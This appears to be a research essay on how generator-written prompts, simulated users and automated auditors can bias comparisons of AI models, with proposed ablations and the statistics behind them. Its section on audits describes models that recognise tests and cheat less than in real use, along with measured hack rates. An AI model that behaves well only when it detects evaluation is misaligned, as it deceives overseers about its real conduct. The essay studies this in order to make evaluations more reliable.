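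Asking the model to behave more realistically may not help. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5 mini, playing the user, to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the agent's success rates moved further from its rates with people.

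Model-written search queries have the same general problem, and here too a second generator would probably share it.

### How much of the gap is real

Seshadri and colleagues also recruited people as users, and reported that simulating users underestimates success on the hardest tasks and overestimates it on moderately difficult ones. They first ran every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and user, then chose three tasks at each success rate from 0% to 100%. US participants succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks where all five simulated runs had failed, and 39.0% of the time on those with a 60% success rate in simulation.

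Part of this pattern would appear even if people and simulated users were equivalent. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the tasks labelled 0% probably had true rates above zero. Success on those tasks would rise in any new set of runs. The overall averages, which avoid most of this problem, are closer, at 45.2% with US participants and 50% in simulation.

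Simulated users also have no single human score to match. GPT-4o succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. This 11-point gap is larger than the one between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5 as simulated users. A study that uses real people as its control therefore has to choose which people, and that choice could change the result as much as the choice of generator does.

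### How a helpful user could favour one agent

An easier conversation may not help all agents equally. In Jain and Sandhu's study, the simulated users' most common fault was giving information too early. One customer, for example, gave a name and phone number before the agent asked for either. GPT-5.5's success rate was only about 4 points lower on average in conversations with this fault. But when it succeeded in those conversations, it made about one fewer tool call, so it did less of the work the task was meant to test.

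GPT-5.5 would probably have asked for the missing details anyway. An agent that tends to guess instead of asking might fail with a reserved customer and succeed with a talkative one. If so, a generator that volunteers information would close the gap between the two agents' scores, even though it resembles neither agent.

The same could happen in coding. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real user who told an agent that an app was "just like not updating". When GPT-5.6 Terra played that user in a replay of the session, it named the faulty line of code and explained how to fix it. The model included code in its messages about 3.5 times as often as real users did. Such help should matter most to agents that are weak at debugging, but neither study tested this.

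### Studies with several agents

The most direct test of an interaction is in *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), a benchmark of assistants that watch what a user does and offer help without being asked. It pairs each of three simulated users (a Claude model, GPT-5 mini and a Qwen model) with each of four assistants (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 4B), and runs 50 scenarios four times each. The scores changed a lot with the simulated user, but the order of the four assistants stayed the same. The simulated user accepted 49.5% of Claude's offers when Claude played the user, and about 80% when GPT-5 mini or Qwen did.

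The paper concludes that there is no same-model bias, because Claude had the highest acceptance rate with every simulated user. This argument has the same weakness as ATAD's argument about which model comes first. Claude's acceptance rate fell by 30 points when Claude played the user. If the runner-up's rate fell by 40 points, from 75% to 35%, Claude gained 10 points on it without any change in the ranking. Claude could equally have lost ground to the runner-up. Comparing how far each assistant's score moved would show which happened.

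The order was also unlikely to change much, since Qwen 3 4B is small and probably far weaker than the other three models. The simulated user is also partly a judge, because it decides whether to accept each offer, so any favouritism could come from its role as user or as judge.

*MIMESIS* (2026) also reports a ranking that stayed the same across simulated users. It compares three versions of an agent: one trained with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user, one trained with the paper's own 9-billion-parameter simulated user, and one trained with that same user plus a further training method. The third version did best and the first did worst with each of the nine simulated users in the evaluation, none of which was used in training. This is good evidence that the improvements don't depend on one simulated user. But all three versions are the same agent with different training, so the result can't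 show whether a generator favours models from its own family.

A model that plays the user can also refuse in the middle of a test. In a persuasion task in the *MIMESIS* evaluation, Claude Opus 5 sometimes refused to play its part, which affected the scores. With a fixed prompt set, a refusal to write a prompt would be obvious before testing began.

### Signs that the simulated user affects agents differently

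Other results point towards an interaction. Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated part of their study with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and five of the simulated users, to check whether these users ranked in about the same order of realism, and found that they did. The results also include a calibration error, which is the gap between an agent's success rate with a simulated user and GPT-5.2's success rate with people, averaged over groups of tasks of similar difficulty.

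With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the user, this gap was 33.9 points for GPT-5.2 and 10.5 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each of the other four simulated users, the two agents' gaps differed by less than 3 points. The agents seem to have performed very differently with GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-5.2 probably did much worse with it than with people, since no simulated user raised GPT-5.2's overall success rate above 77.8%. That would be an interaction between agent and simulated user, but the opposite of favouritism, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.2 come from the same developer. The evidence is limited, because Gemini attempted each task only once per simulated user and no people talked to it.

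Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, paired each of six simulated users with each of four agents on 30 retail tasks, and had each simulated user write in both English and Chinese. Language made no detectable difference to the overall success rate, but it did affect how often one agent got stuck. That agent accounted for all 106 such breakdowns, with a rate of 6.5% when the user wrote in English and 13.1% in Chinese. In a second set of tasks, about airline bookings, its rate was instead higher in English (9.7%) than in Chinese (4.3%).

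A feature of the simulated user's messages can affect one agent but not the others, and the direction of the effect can depend on the tasks. A correction estimated on retail tasks would have made the airline results worse.

Chen's study also gives a reason not to blame the simulated user too quickly. An error in how the test software scored finished conversations had inflated the overall success rate from 65.5% to 94.3%. Fixing it lowered one agent's score by 24 points and another's by 34, and moved DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from first place to third.

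Zhou, Hsu and colleagues provide the clearest sign that the choice of simulated user can change how agents rank. They used six simulated users to replay 351 real sessions in which people had worked with agents on projects such as apps and games. For each simulated user, they ranked the same nine agents by how satisfied that user seemed and compared the result with a ranking based on real users' reactions. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.67 for the method from SimulatorArena, an earlier benchmark, with GPT-5 mini as the user, and 0.44 for their own method with Claude Sonnet 5.

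Nine agents form 36 pairs. A tau of 0.67 means that 30 pairs were in the same order as in the real-user ranking, and 0.44 means that 26 were. The two simulated rankings must disagree on at least four pairs. Some of this disagreement may be noise, and the two methods give the simulated user different instructions, so the model may not be the cause. The scores also came from the simulated users' reactions, which again mixes the roles of user and judge.

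Sonnet 5 came closer to real users' general behaviour than GPT-5 mini did, but its ranking of the agents was less accurate, so a more realistic simulated user doesn't necessarily make a test fairer.

### Deliberate favouritism that the checks missed

Several research groups have built suites of metrics for checking whether a simulated user behaves like a real one. In November 2026, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested whether four of these suites would detect faults in a simulated user. They introduced ten faults, one at a time, into conversations in which GPT-5.6 Terra played the user. To create one of these faults, favouritism, they told the simulated user to excuse a chosen agent's errors, accept its imperfect work and give it warmer feedback.

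None of the four suites detected the favouritism, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks. Three of them did better on other faults, such as switching to another language. SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six of the ten faults, VISTA detected five, and the suite by Zhou, Sun and colleagues detected none. People who saw a normal conversation beside one with favouritism identified the biased one only 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

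A simulated customer who is satisfied doesn't look suspicious in a single conversation. Bias is visible only when comparing how the same customer treats different agents, and most of the metrics look at one conversation at a time or at average behaviour. One simulated user in the study, which had not been told to be biased, answered "perfect" both to an agent that had delivered the requested logo and banner and to one that had delivered only text prompts for making them.

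The researchers' own suite detected the favouritism by checking whether the ranking of agents moved away from the one based on real users. Agreement between the two rankings (Kendall's tau) fell by only 0.04 on average, less than the 0.056 that a single swapped pair would cause among nine agents. The check separated biased sets from fair ones almost perfectly when the bias affected all of the sampled conversations with the favoured agent, but it did little better than chance when the bias affected a tenth of them.

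This method needs a trustworthy ranking from real users, which most people who rely on simulated users don't have. The experiment also introduced the bias through an explicit instruction, so it shows that favouritism could go unnoticed, not that any simulated user in a published benchmark has it. A good score on a realism suite is not evidence that a simulated user is biased or unbiased.

### Audits in which the generator invents the whole situation

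Automated safety audits give the generator even more freedom. In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, three models have separate roles:

- The **auditor** is the generator. It starts from a short description of something to investigate, such as whether a model will hide a mistake from its employer. It writes the background instructions, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools that the evaluated model tries to use.
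- The **target** is the evaluated model.
- The **judge** reads the finished conversation and scores it for behaviours such as deception.

The auditor can also go back to an earlier point and try a different message. Two targets audited from the same description may therefore face different people, documents and amounts of pressure. The auditor can pursue whatever looks promising, which helps it find problems but makes scores harder to compare. An auditor that is better at finding one target's weak spots will make that target look less safe.

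Bloom, an Anthropic tool, divides the work in the same way. When GPT-5 and Grok 4 used it to write political queries for the same task, their queries were noticeably different. Audits don't have τ-bench's software check, so a biased judge can also distort the results.

If researchers run every combination of target, auditor and judge, they can estimate how much of the variance in scores goes with each role, as the paper on SimpleAudit, another auditing tool, does. A large share for the target is reassuring, because it means that scores depend mainly on the model under test. But the auditor's share alone can't show whether the comparison is fair. Suppose two auditors each test two targets, and higher scores mean worse behaviour:

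| | Target A | Target B | Auditor's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor 1 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Auditor 2 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Both auditors give an average score of 40, so the auditor's own share of the variance is zero. The targets average 30 and 50, which accounts for half of the variance. The other half comes from the interaction between auditor and target, since A looks far safer than B with auditor 1 but no different with auditor 2.

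Suppose auditor 2 had given scores of 40 and 80 instead. The auditor would account for a fifth of the variance and the target for four-fifths, but both auditors would still rate A as safer by 40 points. The choice of auditor can therefore account for a sizeable share of the variance without changing the ranking, or for no share and still determine which target ranks as safer. A variance split can reveal favouritism only if it reports the interaction separately.

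### When the target can tell that it is a test

An invented situation can look artificial. A made-up inbox might contain nothing but one incriminating email, or a supposed customer might write like a chatbot. A model that detects the test may behave better than it would in real use, so a flaw shared by all the prompts can affect some models' results more than others'.

Suppose two models both cheat on 20% of real tasks, and neither cheats when it recognises a test. Model A recognises 75% of the auditor's scenarios and model B recognises 25%. If recognition is independent of whether a model would otherwise cheat, the audit will find that A cheats 5% of the time and B 15%. A looks three times as safe only because it is better at recognising tests. This can happen even if the generator resembles neither model.

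The generator's model family could matter too. Current models can often identify which developer's model wrote a text, so a target might more easily recognise an auditor whose style is familiar. This is conjecture, and a target could identify the author without recognising that the conversation is a test.

Petri's developers have tried to make its scenarios more realistic, for example by adding a check that flags unrealistic messages so that the auditor can revise them before the target sees them. In a 2026 study of audits on coding tasks, giving the auditor materials from real deployments raised the realism win rate (how often an audit wins a comparison of realism) from 4.6% to 32.8%. The hack rate (how often the target cheated on the task) did not change significantly.

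This is mildly reassuring. If the targets had been behaving well only because they recognised the test, a large gain in realism might have exposed much more cheating. But the more realistic audits still lost about two-thirds of their comparisons, so the targets may have recognised both versions. The result is also consistent with a small change, or with a rise for one target and a fall for another.

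## How to run an ablation against generic prompts

An ablation repeats an experiment with one component changed. To test whether a generator distorts a comparison between models, researchers can give the same models plainly worded requests that the generator didn't write and see whether the gap between the models changes. A 2026 study of well-being chatbots shows why this test is useful and what it would involve.

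### A case with one generator and six evaluated models

Lalwani and Salam (2026), in *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents*, tested whether chatbots give less safe advice when their instructions ask them to be supportive. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote 40 messages in each of four areas: work and study stress, body image and eating, loneliness, and substance use. In each message, someone describes an unhealthy habit and wants help with it or approval. One of the researchers kept 20 per area. Six models answered all 80 under three system prompts (standing instructions to the model), ranging from an empty prompt to one that demanded strong validation of the user's feelings. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 2 on four aspects of safety and two of care.

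Of the six evaluated models, only Gemini 2.5 Flash belongs to the generator's family. The others are Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3, Qwen3-Next 80B and MiniMax M2.

The strongly validating prompt lowered the average safety score by 0.40 points compared with the empty one. The choice of generator probably matters little for this result, because each model answered the same messages under every system prompt. It could more easily bias the comparison between models. Claude and MiniMax stayed safe under all three prompts and the other four did not. Lalwani and Salam conclude that the choice of model is a critical safety decision. Gemini was among the models that got worse, so nothing suggests that it benefited from the generator, but it might have done even worse on messages from another source. The study can't rule this out, because it varied only the system prompt.

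A distortion unrelated to family seems more likely. The instructions to the generator required a clearly unhealthy behaviour in every message, with enough context that nobody could take it for normal. Real users are often vaguer. A model that detects danger only when the user states it explicitly would look safer on these messages than it would be in use.

### Five versions of the test

An ablation for this study would have five arms, each a different version of the test. The scores below extend the invented scores for models A and B to all five.

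| Arm | Who chose the request | Who chose the wording | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Generator | Generator | 72 | 68 | 4 |
| Second model | Generator | Another model | 70 | 68 | 2 |
| Human restatement | Generator | People | 65 | 66 | −1 |
| Template | Generator | A fixed sentence | 64 | 65 | −1 |
| Real prompts | Users | Users | 58 | 62 | −4 |

In one of the study's messages, someone who drinks alone in a garage wants to hide the bottles from family. A person might restate this as "I drink alone in the garage. How do I hide the bottles from my family?" The template "I {habit}. Help me {goal}." would give "I drink alone in the garage. Help me hide the bottles from my family."

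A's lead falls by 5 points when people restate the original prompts, which changes only the wording. Two of those points also disappear when a second model rewords the requests, so they seem to depend on the generator's own style. The other three disappear only when people do the rewording, so a test that only swapped generators would miss them. This suggests that they come from something the two models' writing has in common.

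The template arm tests whether the result depends on how these particular people write. If A's lead is about the same in both arms, the result probably doesn't.

A loses another 3 points between the human restatements and the real prompts. Topic choice is the obvious explanation, but the typos and missing details in real prompts could also contribute. To isolate the effect of topic, an evaluator can have the same people restate the real prompts in the same plain style, then compare A's lead on those with its lead on their restatements of the generator's requests.

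The second model should be unrelated to the evaluated models and to the judge. The well-being study uses GPT-4o as the judge, so a GPT model would be unsuitable, but a Mistral model would work.

### What has to stay the same

The judge, its version and its criteria should be the same in every arm. The well-being study needs one more precaution because its judge, GPT-4o, read the user's message along with the answer. Rewording the message could therefore change the score even if the answer stayed the same. Showing the judge the same neutral summary of the request in every arm would prevent this.

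A judge that makes mistakes can still compare the arms fairly if its errors don't depend on the arm. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues similarly that when measuring whether a model's behaviour has changed after further training, a judge's blind spots cancel as long as they are the same before and after. Kaplan also points out that providers update models under unchanged names, so researchers should run all the arms at about the same time.

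If the benchmark has an answer key, the ablation must include a check that each restated question still has the same answer. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) used a model that judged whether a reader who saw only the new version would reach the original answer. Changing "30 minutes" to "half an hour" passes, but changing "8 days" to "72 hours" does not.

The restatement should also contain the same information. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) told its rewriting model to keep everything in the original and add nothing, then had another model check that the correct answers still followed from the text. It discarded doubtful cases, accepting that some good ones would be lost. An ablation that filters items this way should drop each discarded item from every arm, so that all arms contain the same questions.

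Well-being messages have no answer key, but a checker can confirm that a restatement keeps the habit, motive and request in the original message. A restatement that keeps all three also keeps the generator's tendency to spell everything out. Testing whether real users are vaguer requires the real prompts.

You can't hold difficulty completely fixed, because a change in difficulty is part of what the experiment measures. If plain wording makes a question equally hard for both models, that difficulty doesn't affect the comparison between them.

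### The calculation for two models

For each item, take A's change between arms and subtract B's:

d = (A's score on the original − A's score on the generic version) − (the same difference for B)

When both models get the original right, d is 1 if only A gets the generic version wrong and 0 if both do. The interaction is the average of d over all items. With the invented scores, it is (72 − 65) − (68 − 66) = 5 points.

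The standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by the square root of the number of items. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.6, with each answer scored 0 or 1. With 400 items the standard error is 0.6 / 20 = 0.03, or 3 points, and the 95% interval around the 5-point effect runs from −0.9 to 10.9. The experiment could find exactly the right effect and still not exclude zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point effect, it needs

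n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.6 / 0.05]² ≈ 1,130 items

With 400 items the chance is only about 38%.

The figure of 0.6 is an assumption, roughly what we would get if each model's result changed between arms on 18% of items, independently of the other model. There is little data on how often results change when only the wording does, but Singh (2026) measured something similar in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*. In the middle half of 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, the two models had different results on 6.4% to 22.5% of items. If rewording had effects in this range, detecting the 5-point effect would require about 400 to 1,400 items. A pilot with 100 items would give a better estimate.

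Kaplan's method includes comparing two samples from the same unchanged model to confirm that the difference is about zero. A similar check would be useful for the ablation, with researchers running the original prompts twice and treating the second run as the generic arm. The spread of d in this test shows how much of the noise comes from models answering differently each time. In Kaplan's experiments, this variability added more noise than the judge did.

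*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends collecting several answers to each prompt, which reduces this part of the noise. If this part makes up half of the variance, averaging four answers per prompt lowers the number of items needed from 1,130 to about 710.

Real prompts are harder to use because they have no counterpart in the original arm, so the ablation has to compare A's average lead on one set with its average lead on the other. If A and B get different results on 30% of items, detecting a 5-point change in A's lead takes about 1,880 items in each arm. Testing topic choice therefore takes more items than testing wording.

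The well-being study has only 80 messages. If the standard deviation of d were 0.6 on its scale of 0 to 2, an ablation with those messages would reliably detect only interactions of about 0.19 points or more, nearly half the size of the study's main effect. The paper includes only a template of the generator's instructions, without the example messages that were inserted into it. Other researchers could use the template to produce similar messages, but would need their own examples and access to the same Gemini version.

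### More than two models

With more models, a regression does the same job:

score = model + source + model × source + item + noise

The model × source term is the interaction. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, gives a version for several models on one set of questions, with no source term. For an ablation, it can be extended in the notation of lme4, a standard statistics package:

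score ~ model * source + (1|item) + (1|item:source) + (1|item:model)

The terms in brackets allow for requests that are hard for every model, wordings that are hard for every model, and requests that suit one model in every wording. These three effects also cancel in the two-model calculation. Leaving out terms like these makes the estimate less precise. Mandujano Reyes first fitted a statistical model with a term for each subject but none for each question, and the standard error was 0.0157. Adding the question term reduced it to 0.0130.

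Six restatements of one request aren't six independent items, so Kaplan treats 180 prompts made from 30 questions as 30 units. If many items share a topic or a source document, the analysis needs clustered standard errors, which allow for similar results within a group. In Mandujano Reyes's simulations, these averaged 1.4 to 2.1 times the ordinary standard errors.

Testing every pair of models separately produces false alarms. In a simulation with four equally good models, uncorrected tests found at least one difference 19% of the time, and a standard correction reduced this to 4%. Software such as *evalci* (2026) makes these corrections automatically. An ablation can largely avoid the problem by naming one main comparison in advance, between the generator's relatives and all the other models.

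However, that comparison needs several relatives. The well-being study has only one Gemini model, so an interaction could be a quirk of that model no matter how many messages are used. A permutation test shows this limit because it treats each model as a single observation. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) used one in *AlienBench* to compare five open-weight models with five proprietary ones. They calculated the difference for all 252 ways of splitting the ten models into two equal groups, then checked how unusual the real split's difference was. With one relative among six models, there are only six possible splits, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/6, or about 0.17. With three relatives among ten models, it could be as low as 1/120.

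An ablation for the well-being study should therefore add more Gemini models. These should include Gemini 3 Pro Preview itself, since in RankJudge the advantage seemed to go mainly to the exact model that wrote the test.

The unrelated models should be about as strong as the related ones, because a change of wording can affect strong and weak models differently. Thakur and colleagues had Mistral Large reword 1,500 problems in about 20 ways each and tested eight open-weight models on them. Rewording could usually lower a strong model's score more than raise it, while the reverse was true for the weakest models. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-20B got 94.8% right in the original wording but only 38.0% right in every wording. On a much harder set, Mistral 7B got 9.0% right in the original wording and 46.6% right in at least one wording.

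Much of this comes from the upper and lower limits of the scale. The best and worst of 20 wordings are also a poor guide to the average effect of a single wording. But if A is strong and B is weak, rewording could change the gap between them without any favouritism.

Analysing odds instead of percentages helps with this. Suppose easier wording raises B from 60% to 70% and A from 90% to 93.3%. B gains 10 points and A only 3.3, which looks like an interaction. But B's odds of a right answer rise from 1.5 to 2.33 and A's from 9 to 14, a 56% increase for both. A logistic version of the regression would find no interaction. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

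### Showing that an advantage is too small to matter

A non-significant result, like those for the retail benchmark, doesn't show that the prompts are fair. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends an equivalence test. Before collecting the data, researchers choose a margin, the smallest effect that would matter to them. If the 90% interval for the effect lies entirely inside the margin, they can conclude that any real effect is too small to matter.

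The margin should depend on the decision. A leads B by 4 points on the original prompts, and an unfair advantage of 4 points would explain the whole lead, so a margin of 3 points in either direction would be reasonable. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 points to test whether models do equally well in both languages. All 12 models in the test passed, although four had detectable differences of up to 4.8 points. The 10-point margin matched the width of the benchmark's difficulty bands, but it would be too wide for an ablation because it could pass a set of prompts that gave A 5 extra points.

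*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) gives a formula for the sample size. With a standard deviation of 0.6, no true effect and 80% power, a 5-point margin needs about 1,230 items and a 3-point margin about 3,430. Singh's formula for the same test gives smaller sample sizes, which provide only about 60% power instead of the stated 80%.

The number of items required grows with the square of the precision. In the retail benchmark, the top two models were 0.3 points apart. Ruling out an advantage of that size would take about 343,000 items, which is too many for any realistic ablation.

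Here is how four invented results would look with a 3-point margin:

| Items | Estimate | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5.0 | −0.9 to 10.9 | 0.1 to 9.9 | Undecided |
| 3,430 | 5.0 | 3.0 to 7.0 | 3.3 to 6.7 | A has an advantage that matters |
| 3,430 | 0.5 | −1.5 to 2.5 | −1.2 to 2.2 | Any advantage is too small to matter |
| 14,400 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.7 to 2.3 | A has an advantage, but a negligible one |

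Reporting the narrowest margin that the data would pass, after running the experiment, shows which effects the data rule out but not whether the remaining ones are small enough to ignore. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports margins of this kind and calls them exclusion bounds for that reason. Margins set in advance seem to be rare. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as its original and found none with a margin set in advance.

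### Cost and other practical objections

Cost is the usual reason for not involving people. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* had GPT-4o mini paraphrase nearly 53,000 questions five times each because doing so by hand was infeasible. An ablation is much smaller. Having people restate 1,130 prompts would cost about $3,400, not counting the cost of checking them, at about $3 per prompt, which is roughly what crowdworkers have earned for writing test scenarios. Researchers can reuse the restated prompts with new models, at least until the prompts leak into training data.

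For a small benchmark like the well-being study's, people's restatements should probably replace the original prompts. The ablation is more useful when the generator has written many thousands of prompts or regularly produces new ones, because we can then learn something about the rest by testing a sample.

Another objection is that whoever restates the prompts adds their own style. A second model will certainly do so to some extent, and its style might happen to suit A or B. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), three models rewrote human-written texts under neutral instructions, such as to use clear and straightforward language, which showed what the rewriting itself changed. The second model could likewise reword the real users' prompts. If this changes A's lead, the second model's style has an effect of its own.

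Thakur and colleagues found that rewording the problems with Qwen3 30B instead of Mistral Large changed the average share of problems that models lost by only 1.7 points. This is somewhat reassuring, but an average over eight models could hide an effect on one of them. For the human arm, several people should share the work, and they should not use AI tools.

Restating can also make prompts less realistic or change how hard they are. Thakur and colleagues found that rewordings turned the fewest correct answers into wrong ones when they kept the problem at about the same length, which is a reason to ask people to stay close to the original length. But if the generator's prompts are long because they contain details no user would mention, keeping the length will keep those details too. Finding out whether that matters requires the real prompts.

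### Generic prompts are not neutral

The wording of a plain prompt can still affect the results. In AlienBench, ten models describe an imaginary creature from another planet, and judges count how many of its features differ from those of animals on Earth. Across five rewordings written by people for the same purpose, the median rank correlation between the models' scores was 0.75, so the rankings differed noticeably. Some of this difference may be noise. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen average over six prompts to reduce wording effects, and an ablation could likewise use several restatements of each request.

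An older image benchmark, *Human Preference Score v2*, shows that making prompts generic can also remove something that matters. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) found that 28.5% of the prompts in DiffusionDB, a large public collection of prompts from real users, contained "artstation" (the name of an art website) and about 15% named the artist Greg Rutkowski. They considered these prompts unfair because image models that had not seen such words in training might not respond to them, so they had ChatGPT remove the style words and describe each image in one plain sentence.

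This removed content as well as style. One user asked for a Star Wars portrait of Robert Redford as the character Jacen Solo. ChatGPT's version kept the character, the costume and the sad expression but left out Redford. Another prompt asked for the goddess Isis as a Renaissance oil painting, and the new version didn't mention painting. Both rewrites would fail the check for equal information described above.

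Wu and colleagues acknowledged that ChatGPT might introduce a bias of its own, though they had not noticed one. They could have tested for it by comparing model rankings on the raw and cleaned prompts, but they did not. In their results, DeepFloyd-XL ranked ninth of 20 models on the cleaned concept-art prompts, fourth on DrawBench (200 prompts from an earlier paper) and joint second on captions of real photos. These sets also differ in subject and style, so the cleaning may not have caused the differences in rank.

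The cleaning made the test fairer if the aim is to compare how well models draw, because a model shouldn't lose points for never having seen a website's name. But if the aim is to find the model that will serve these users best, the style words are part of what they want, and a model that ignores them is worse.

An ablation shows that A does better, relative to B, on one set of prompts than on the other. It can't establish that the generic prompts are right and the generator's are biased. Which set to trust depends on which is closer to the intended use.

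### Removing prompts at random tests something else

A benchmark's developers may test their prompt set in a way that looks like an ablation but doesn't remove the generator's influence. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) had a Gemini 1.5 model list everyday things and a way in which pictures of each could vary, such as apples and their colour. People then compared how varied the images from five models were. Three (Imagen 3, Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2) come from Google, which also makes Gemini, and the other two were DALL-E 3 and Flux 1.1.

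To find out whether 86 prompts were enough, Albuquerque and colleagues removed some at random and repeated the analysis with 74, 64, 54 and 24. The results stayed the same with 74 prompts, but with fewer, some differences between models were no longer significant.

This is a sensible test of whether the set is large enough, but it can't detect a bias from the generator. If Gemini had picked things that Google's models draw in many different ways, a random half of the list would favour those models just as much on average, and the advantage would be harder to detect with fewer prompts.

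Restating the prompts more plainly wouldn't help much either, because they are already as plain as "An image of an apple". They also follow examples from the researchers, so the generator had little influence on the wording. The generator did supply the list of things and the attribute to vary for each. The right ablation would have people choose the attributes and make a new list, perhaps of things that users often ask image models to draw.

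The published ranking shows no obvious favouritism towards Google. Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 did best, and neither Imagen 2.5 nor Muse 2.2 was significantly better than any other model. But this evidence has the same weakness as Gemini's poor result in the well-being study, because Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 might have done even worse on another list of prompts.

### Reading the results and publishing them

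The pattern across the arms suggests what to do next:

- If A's lead shrinks when a second model rewords the prompts, and human restatements shrink it no further, the generator's own style is the likely cause. Mixing in prompts from other generators would dilute it.
- If the lead shrinks only when people or a template do the rewording, other generators probably share the cause, and mixing them won't help much. The benchmark needs plainer prompts.
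- If the lead survives every restatement but not the real prompts, the generator's topics or its level of detail probably suit A. Rebalancing the topics to match real use is a reasonable first step.
- If every change is within the margin, the generator's prompts are good enough for comparing these models.

These patterns show favouritism only if the models that benefit are related to the generator. A result applies only to the generator and evaluated models in the experiment, so a new release from the generator's family would need its own run.

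Researchers should check each topic as well as the total. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found that the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour had not changed, although the scores for two of them clearly had. The largest of seven differences may be large by chance, so Kaplan wrote new questions for those two before drawing conclusions. Researchers who find an interaction in one topic should do the same.

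The most useful thing to publish is every model's score in each arm, along with the prompts and the instructions given to the people who restated them. Readers also need to know how many items the checks removed and when the researchers chose the margin. Singh proposes that anyone claiming two models are equivalent should state the margin, run a paired test, report how many individual results changed, compare the sample size with the size required, and release the result for each item. This standard would suit an ablation too.

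A small average difference can hide many individual changes, so the number of changes matters too. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of a model scored 0.58 points apart but got different results on 17.7% of the questions. None of the 16 claims in the audit came with item-by-item results for the tasks it relied on. Item-by-item results let other researchers try a different definition of the generator's family or a stricter margin without running the models again.
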